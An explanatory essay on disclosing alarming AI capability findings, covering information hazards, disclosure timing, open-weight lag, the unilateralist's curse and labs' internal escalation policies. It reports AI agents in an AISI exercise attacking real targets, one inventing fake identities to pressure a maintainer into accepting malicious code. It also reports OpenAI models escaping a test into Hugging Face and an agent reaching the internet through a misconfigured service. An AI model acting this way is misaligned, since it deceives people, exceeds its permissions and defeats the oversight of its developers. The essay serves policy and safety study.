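# When researchers should disclose alarming AI capability findings, and to whom

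## What makes a finding alarming, and who could be told

People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes learn that a system can do, or has already produced, something dangerous. They then have to decide whom to tell, how much, and how soon. Physicists faced this choice over nuclear fission, biologists have faced it over altered viruses, and security researchers face it constantly over software flaws. AI complicates the choice because testing one model can reveal dangers in several fields, and the people best placed to act on the findings may not work in AI.

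A *capability finding* is evidence that an AI system can do something, or has produced a result, that changes what it or its users could do. Many such findings are welcome, but one becomes alarming when the change could do serious harm and the people who would have to prevent that harm are unprepared. How alarming a finding is remains a matter of judgement, and Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, lists questions that can inform it, including how many people the harm could reach, what resources an attacker would need, how soon the harm could happen, and whether anyone could limit or reverse it afterwards.

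### Three kinds of finding

The most familiar kind of alarming finding is that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found such an ability in Claude Mythos Preview, which the company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

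A dangerous result is knowledge that a system has produced, typically of a weakness in something that many people rely on or may soon rely on. Working with the same model, a researcher at Anthropic developed an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The attack improves on earlier ways of recovering a user's secret signing key. Anyone with the skill to follow such an attack can use it without the model that found it.

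The third kind is dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people or acting beyond the assigned task. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access enabled and the developers' misuse filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was still in a test, so the incident is better evidence that such behaviour can happen than of how often it would.

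These kinds of finding overlap, since an agent must have some ability in order to deceive anyone, but the people who could be told about them differ. HAWK has authors whom a finder can contact. Unsanctioned behaviour concerns the model's developer and everyone who runs similar agents. An ability may have no obvious owner. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can patch.

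Nobody has settled what counts as a "dangerous" capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research, many of whom volunteered that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, a company afraid of liability may report everything and overwhelm whoever reads the reports, or it may withhold a finding for fear that the report would not be legally protected.

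### The parts of a disclosure

Researchers can share some parts of a finding and withhold others. Suppose a model discovers a flaw in a common web server. The researchers could reveal only that a serious flaw exists. They could also reveal what the flaw is, or what instructions, tools and computing time they used to get the model to find it. Finally, they could share the model itself, which could find other flaws.

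The risk differs from part to part, and the usual vocabulary for it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads, will do harm or help someone to do harm. The definition excludes false rumours, which also do damage but are a separate problem. Three of Bostrom's types of hazard come up often in disclosure decisions.

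- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea without the details. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible encourages others to try it.
- An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a worried discussion of one of them shortens the search.

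Someone who withholds the data behind a finding may still reveal the idea, and even withholding the idea may attract attention. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable.

A 2026 case from quantum computing shows how one part of a finding can give away the next. No AI model made the discovery, but the researchers drew an unusually clear line between what they published and what they withheld. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic curve cryptography behind Bitcoin and much of the web's security. It would need no more than 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (resource-intensive elementary operations), or 1,450 qubits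 and 70 million gates. The researchers withheld the circuits, which are the design of the computation, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic construction that lets outsiders check a claim without learning the details behind it. This would tell defenders how near the danger was without giving attackers instructions.

The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), the member of the Google team who had found the improvement, describes what happened in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. The most resource-intensive step in the attack is a multiplication, and four months before the announcement the team had published a way to do multiplication in less space, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. A reader who knew that better attack circuits existed had only to put the two papers together. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for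 Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, did so from France, using about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's version.

Gidney expects such secrets to fail in other cases too. Announcing a solution but refusing to share it attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing, a hundred times the usual number could start working on it. Because they know an answer exists, they don't have to wonder whether to look for it. The announcement also identifies the people a thief or a hostile government could pressure for the details. Gidney now favours open publication, whereas the joint paper held that it had become prudent to stop publishing details of improved attacks.

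The case doesn't quite settle that disagreement. The multiplication technique was already published, so someone might have rebuilt the circuits without any announcement. How much a two-month delay helps also depends on how long the repair takes. Two months is plenty for a software flaw that a maintainer can fix in a week, but replacing a blockchain's cryptography takes far longer.

The model is what finders most often withhold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography, a family of schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, but had not released the Claude models that found it, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Navaie (2026) argues more generally, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, that researchers should separate openness about evidence from openness about capability. Similarly,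 drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects without publishing how to synthesise the drug. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details cut, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release with an immediate notice that something is being held back.

### The possible recipients

The smallest group that could be told is the finder's own organisation. If that is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, it can act on the model directly by restricting who uses it, pausing its deployment, or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The next group is outside experts, who usually can't remove the danger but can judge whether the finding is real, sometimes better than its finders can. Rival researchers and companies can check whether their own models have the same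 capability and hold back similar work, but they can also rush to reproduce it.

The next group is the *defenders*, anyone who can reduce the harm that a finding makes possible. A software maintainer can repair a flaw. A DNA synthesis company, which makes genetic material for customers, can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A compute provider, which rents out the hardware that models run on, can refuse to host a model. Governments have powers that the others lack. O'Brien and colleagues mention ordering tests of comparable models, compelling a company to tighten its security, restricting exports and warning allies. A government can also advise everyone. Chowdhary (2026) reported in December, in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, that the US National Security Agency had joined large technology companies in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant encryption.

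The public is the largest group a researcher could tell. Its members can take precautions, catch mistakes and press for laws, but they also include the people the researcher would most like to keep the details from.

Anthropic told several of these groups about the attack on HAWK. It consulted academics to confirm its findings, sent the attack to HAWK's authors in June 2026, and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. When it published, the news also went to the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency.

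It is often unclear who should be told about a finding. The Partnership on AI notes that it is hard to keep a danger quiet while looking for the people who could reduce it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a coordination centre that would receive reports of flaws in AI systems and route them, since the data suppliers, developers and other companies behind one product may all need to know. Cybersecurity has working channels for such warnings, but War on the Rocks observed that biology has no ready-made ones between government and industry.

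Different recipients also need different amounts of detail. A legislator deciding whether to fund DNA screening, for example, does not need to see the dangerous sequence itself. Experts at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

### The harms of speaking and the harms of silence

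Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publicise weaknesses. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, summarise the two extreme positions. Advocates of "no disclosure" hold that publicising a weakness shows attackers how to exploit it. Advocates of "full disclosure" answer that it also lets people protect themselves and gives vendors a reason to fix the problem.

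The most obvious harm of disclosing a finding is misuse, but disclosure can also encourage racing. A rival who learns that something is possible has a reason to build it, and Bostrom calls the resulting risk to one's own competitive position a competitiveness hazard. His reasoning about weapons suggests that the harm can go beyond lost advantage. If a country can keep its secrets only long enough to stay about one generation ahead of its enemy, inventing faster may just lead both sides to more destructive weapons sooner.

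Disclosure can also cause panic. The value of a cryptocurrency rests partly on confidence, so Babbush and colleagues think an unfounded estimate of the quantum threat could itself be an attack. They tried to limit the fear by stating which parts of the system a quantum computer would not break, such as Bitcoin's process for adding new blocks.

Keeping a finding secret leaves defenders unwarned. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only while attackers either don't know about an ability or can't get access to a model that has it. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning about the ability for a while, but that time is wasted if nobody builds a defence. Secrecy does little to keep them from getting a model, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling and more groups can afford one.

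Keeping a finding secret also lets its errors survive. Two weeks after Google published its zero-knowledge proof, *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, revealed flaws in the published code. The flaws had let the firm produce a "proof" of a better circuit than Google's without any scientific advance. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood. Outsiders could find the flaws because Google had made the code public. Such checking may be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers rated by one person are thin evidence, but they suggest that the practice isn't common.

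Finally, the public and its representatives can't decide well about dangers they haven't heard of. O'Brien and colleagues quote US congressman Ted Lieu, who told a reporter that a general fear of advanced models was not enough to legislate on, and that a lawmaker needs to know what the threat is.

A researcher can always publish later but can never take a publication back, which seems to favour caution. Crootof accepts this point but warns that applying it strictly would paralyse research, and that an organisation can overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Failing to warn people is just as irreversible if an attacker finds the same flaw first, which also weakens the case for waiting.

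### Disclosing a finding is not releasing a model

A developer can tell people about a model's capabilities without giving them access to the model, and can also release a model without disclosing what it found. In 2019, OpenAI described what its language model GPT-2 could do while at first holding back the full version. Anyone can read about the behaviour of Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, but in August 2026 Anthropic was offering the model by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Disclosure can also come before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, wants developers to share early signs of a high-impact capability as soon as they identify them, before deployment. A developer that decides to keep a model private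 therefore still has to decide whom to tell about it.

Who can be told depends partly on where the finder works. An employee of a frontier developer often sees the evidence first and in full, with access to the model and the method. But the employer usually controls publication, and it has commercial reasons to advertise impressive results and hide embarrassing ones. The employee first has to decide whom to tell inside the company.

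An outside *evaluator*, a person or body that tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, also depends on the developer, but for access to models. A contractor needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model and may need its goodwill to see the next one. A government evaluator is more independent, though AISI could switch off the misuse filters only because the developers trusted it as a testing partner. After alerting GitHub, the platform where the agents had acted, AISI still published an account that named both companies' models and admitted its own monitoring failures.

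Academics are usually the freest to publish and have the strongest career reasons to do so. A grant or conference may even require open data. But academics often lack inside access and a reliable place to send a warning. Many developers pay outsiders only for reports of security flaws, and Stanford CRFM wants them to accept reports of safety flaws too. Legal risk is another concern. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop called for safe harbours, rules that shield people who report in good faith, because anyone who knows of a danger may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress it.

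## How long to wait before telling more people

How long researchers should wait between telling the first people and telling everyone else depends on how fast defenders can fix the problem and how soon attackers would learn of it anyway.

### A simple model of the delay

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the finding is a weakness in a widely used system. L is the yearly loss if every system is exposed and an attacker certainly knows of the weakness. The rate of loss at any moment is L times the share of systems still exposed times the probability that an attacker knows. The finder has three options.

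- If the finder tells nobody, every system stays exposed for ever. Sooner or later an attacker discovers the weakness, and from then on the losses continue at the full rate without end.
- If the finder warns defenders privately, they repair systems at a rate m, so the share still exposed after t years is e^(−mt). Attackers learn of the weakness at a rate h, either through *rediscovery* (finding it independently) or through leaks, so the probability that one knows after t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Multiplying these together and adding up the losses over all future years gives a total of L·h/(m(m+h)).
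- If the finder publishes, the repair goes faster, at a rate p, because more people work on it and users hurry to install it. But attackers know from the first day, and the total loss is L/p.

If m is 1 a year and p is 2 a year, defenders repair about 63% of systems within a year of a private warning, or 86% within a year of publication. If attackers learn slowly, with h at 0.5 a year, the loss is 0.33L after a private warning and 0.5L after publication, so the private warning is better. If h is 2 a year, the loss after a private warning rises to 0.67L, and publication is better. The two losses are equal when h is m²/(p − m), which here is 1 a year. If publicity doesn't speed up repair at all, the private warning is always better.

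A finder can also warn defenders first and publish later. In the model, the best time to publish is when the probability that an attacker already knows reaches m/p, which is 50% here. Until then, the harm of informing attackers outweighs the benefit of a faster repair, but waiting any longer delays the repair for too little protection.

| Rate at which attackers learn (h) | Private warning only | Immediate publication | Private warning, then publication at the best time |
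|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 0.33L | 0.50L | 0.29L (publish after 17 months) |
| 1 a year | 0.50L | 0.50L | 0.38L (publish after 8 months) |
| 2 a year | 0.67L | 0.50L | 0.43L (publish after 4 months) |

The combination does best in every row, even where attackers are quick. Security researchers give software makers fixed disclosure deadlines for roughly this reason. The combination fails when a weakness has no repair, because m and p are then both zero and publication only brings the harm forward, by an average of 1/h years. With h at 0.5, keeping quiet would delay the harm by two years on average, and somebody could use that time to look for a repair.

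The model leaves out several effects. It treats m and h as separate, although each extra defender who gets a warning could leak it. The repair can also reveal the weakness. A software project may publish a fix in its source code before users receive the update, and Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an AI model could turn such fixes into working attacks in the meantime. Publication may also raise L by attracting attackers who would not otherwise have searched for the weakness. Some owners never repair their systems, so exposure doesn't fall to zero.

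The model also leaves out racing, panic and the errors that go uncorrected in secret work. Its rates are constant, whereas h could jump on the day a more capable AI model comes out.

### How often other people find the same flaw

The best evidence on h comes from computer security, where researchers have dated records of who found what. Much of it concerns *zero-day* vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), published by the US research organisation RAND, examined a collection of zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016 to see how many had since been found and made public by other people.

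After 90 days, others had found only 0.87% of the flaws, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. That rose to about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public. In the model, 5.7% a year means an h of about 0.06. The loss is then 0.06L with a private warning and still 0.5L with immediate publication.

Figures this low also strengthen the case for telling nobody, an option that matters to intelligence agencies that want to use flaws themselves. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if the agencies' own experience is similar, prompt disclosure brings them relatively little benefit. But the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and the study measured how often flaws become public. Critics of secrecy worry more about an adversary who finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which public records wouldn't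 show.

A second study found much more rediscovery. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, gathered records of more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had been rediscovered, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

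These figures correct the first version of the study, which used labels in Chrome's database that also marked repeat reports by one person and duplicates generated by Google's testing software. Rechecking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by 3%, which didn't change the overall picture.

The gap between the two studies is wider than it looks from the headline percentages. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so a second party found at least 6% of Chrome's flaws within a month. In RAND's collection, others had found less than 1% of the flaws after three months.

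The studies probably disagree because they covered different kinds of flaw. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws, often for company rewards, and they tend to find the same ones. Herr and colleagues note that groups with different skills aren't necessarily looking for the same flaws. An intelligence agency has the engineers to combine several obscure flaws into one attack, while a less skilled group may have to wait for a flaw that gives access by itself. An obscure flaw would therefore stay secret longer than an easy one, so a finder who wants to estimate h should ask how many people are searching in the same place with similar tools.

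Averages can also be a poor guide to a single case. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Leaks are even harder to predict. When the Shadow Brokers group leaked flaws that the US National Security Agency had been keeping, outsiders had found and patched only one of the five serious ones, so the leak exposed the other four at once.

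Both datasets end by 2017, before AI models could do much of this work. Thousands of people can now rent the same model and run nearly the same search on the same code, so rediscovery is probably more common, though neither study can show by how much.

### How long an AI company stays ahead

If a researcher needed a very capable AI model to make a finding, other people may not be able to repeat it until they have a comparable model. Rival companies often have one already. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on a general index kept by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's newest model close behind. A competitor's model can probably find anything that one company's released model can.

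Companies can restrict who uses their closed models and for what, but anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it privately. The time between the release of the leading closed models and comparable open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a few companies can control access to a dangerous ability.

Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test scores, and their results differ a lot. In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind. That same month, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reported an average lag of about 4 months since January.

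Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates may be more accurate.

The lag also changes from week to week. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, a closed model had reached its score 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several other major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

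The estimates for cyberattacks are closer together. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and on attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step one that Mythos Preview had completed. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

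AISI cautioned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. By September one had come close. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but an outside estimate of the gap is only a little longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

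If a finding stays exclusive for six months on average, h is 2 a year, more than thirty times the rate implied by the RAND study. Under the model's invented repair rates, a finder would do best to publish after about four months.

The lag only roughly approximates h, though, and could be off in either direction. Someone with a suitable model still has to think of the right question, which could take years. A company may also have used its own model privately for months before releasing it, as Raschka notes, so its real head start may be longer than the published lag. On the other hand, a person who already knows that an answer exists may manage with a weaker model, much as Schrottenloher rebuilt Google's withheld circuits after the announcement. More people can also afford to try, since AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with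 GLM-5.2.

A delay of a few months does little good if nobody uses it to prepare defences. Soon after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI had AI researchers act as a review panel for hypothetical discoveries. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded from the exercise, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, that one group's silence may delay similar research by only a few months or years. They suggest asking how much time the defences need, and whether a few organisations could put them in place if warned early.

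### Why publication helps defenders more in software

How long to wait also depends on how much publication speeds up the repair. AI researchers first borrowed their approach from computer security. OpenAI used that field's term when it called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and its critics drew on the field too. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version to show that an attacker could also reproduce it. One of them objected to a delay of several months when software makers often get only about one month to fix a flaw.

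Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the comparison held. In their framework, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have got it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can spread.

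Software does well on most of these points. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. The RAND figures fit that argument badly. If flaws are plentiful, two people searching separately may well find different ones. The argument from easy patching doesn't depend on whether attackers would have found the same flaw.

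Other fields lack an easy patch. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine, so a paper on making a pathogen may do little to help defenders. Drones can approach an oil facility along more paths than the facility's operators can block. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. In the model, publication in these cases barely raises the repair rate, and attackers still learn everything on the first day.

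Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI research than in computer security. They were thinking largely of text generators, and no patch can stop the fake news these produce. Some of the findings of 2026 are different. If an AI model discovers a flaw in a browser, its developers can patch it, so the computer security argument for openness applies in full. But no single update removes the model's general ability to find such flaws, so the argument doesn't apply to that ability. An AI-designed pathogen would raise the same disclosure problems as other dangerous findings in biology.

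Researchers can shift the balance toward defenders by putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing them. But defensive knowledge sometimes helps attackers too, since they can learn how to avoid a detector by studying its design.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise every team could publish because it expected the others to.

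### When several teams have the same finding

The risk of a mistaken publication grows with the number of teams that could publish. Suppose ten teams have separately made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For N teams that each have a probability q of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

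*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It can arise even if no team is selfish or biased, because the team most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. The paper's example is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism every government that knew it had kept secret. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, a US magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War.

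The 65% figure holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that rely on the same evidence and advisers tend to be wrong together, which brings the chance of a mistaken publication closer to the 10% for a single team. Even so, a finding is much harder to keep quiet when ten laboratories have it than when two do, and a finder should allow for that when estimating h.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. This is often the obvious thing to do, but it requires the teams to know about one another, and they may disagree about whether to share the information.

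A team can also correct for the curse by itself, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth because the winner has usually overestimated it. Each team assumes that it is the most optimistic and asks whether publication would still look worthwhile if all the others had decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of acting and each team's error both have a standard deviation of 1. A single team should act if its estimate is above zero. With two teams the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. The calculation requires a guess at how many other teams there are, and in real decisions the other numbers are rarely known so precisely.

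Under the third remedy, each team keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide, through a law, an established procedure or a vote. If voting is impossible, a team can choose to publish only if it believes most of the others would agree. Voting works very well in theory. If each of the ten teams has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to publish is about one in 7,000. National laws work less well, because the country most in favor of publication can still allow it.

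It isn't obvious who should vote, either. Limiting the vote to those able to publish excludes everyone else the decision affects. It also excludes people who could have made the discovery but chose not to because they thought it dangerous, which tilts the vote towards publication. AI researchers seem to want a shared procedure without agreeing on its content. Of the 20 whom Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed, some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others favoured sharing only within trusted groups. But the consensus was that any restrictions should be the same across the field.

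The main objection to conformity is that many valuable disclosures have come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general.

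Bostrom and colleagues concede that historical evidence may not support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They add that even if acting alone has mostly worked out well, that may be because other pressures used to make people too deferential.

Those pressures differ among researchers. Academics are usually free to publish, so they have good reason to correct for the unilateralist's curse. Company employees are already under strong pressure to stay silent, and deferring even more to others could make matters worse.

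The same arithmetic applies when people need a warning. If ten organisations must all approve it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An agreement to keep a finding secret until every party consents to its release has the same flaw, which gets worse as more parties join. Letting a majority decide protects against both a single mistaken veto and a single mistaken publication.

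## Reporting inside the organisation, and what staff can do if nothing happens

An employee who finds something alarming in an unreleased model usually has to persuade the employer before anyone else hears of it. The large developers publish rules for what should happen next. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares these rules and lists conditions for halting development and arrangements for oversight among their shared features. The rules centre on *capability thresholds*, abilities that a company describes in advance and plans to respond to with stronger protections.

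### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's testers first look for abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into three tiers of cyberattack ability. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Test scores rarely settle which tier a model belongs in, because a poor score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI therefore treats a result as the least the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model was.

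The evidence then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. Its role is set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that still applies. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If it reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development.

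OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule in August 2026. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met a higher security standard. OpenAI made this public eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. This was partly because of Astra and partly because, in July, OpenAI models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

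Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

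Anthropic is no longer committed to stopping when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but an employee who reports a crossed threshold can't be sure that it will.

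Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out a similar process in less detail. Testers watch for "critical capability levels", and the company draws up a response plan when a model gets close to one. Under the February 2025 version, these plans went to internal safety and compliance councils for approval. The company also reviews *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, for public releases. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Neither version of the framework gave a deadline in hours or days for telling the councils.

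### How fast the companies must act

OpenAI and Anthropic do set some time limits. The limits for halting a model are in OpenAI's August announcement and its *Control Room*, which describes a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI adopted limits for publishing incidents in September, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

| Event | Required response | Time limit |
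|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring picks up worrying activity | Alert the responsible teams | 30 minutes (a target) |
| The alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary | Pause the activity unless the teams can show that it is a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI staff decide to halt a research job | Stop the model's output | 35 seconds |
| OpenAI has an incident ready for disclosure | Publish it | 6 business days, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation |
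| Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis | 30 days |
| Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report | Tell the board and the Trust | "Promptly" |

The shortest deadlines apply when a model is currently misbehaving. Companies have no comparable deadline for deciding whether a capability has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 30-day period, for example, starts only once the company has decided, so a long internal debate wouldn't break the rule.

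A real case soon tested OpenAI's half-hour rule. On 20 September an agent in a training exercise exploited a misconfigured address-lookup service to reach the internet, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. Control Room can now halt a job almost immediately once people decide to, but it doesn't speed up their decision.

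During the pause, OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The team that wants to continue would then have to show that the run is safe enough, whereas normally a worried researcher has to show that it is dangerous enough to stop. A missing test would count against continuing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation.

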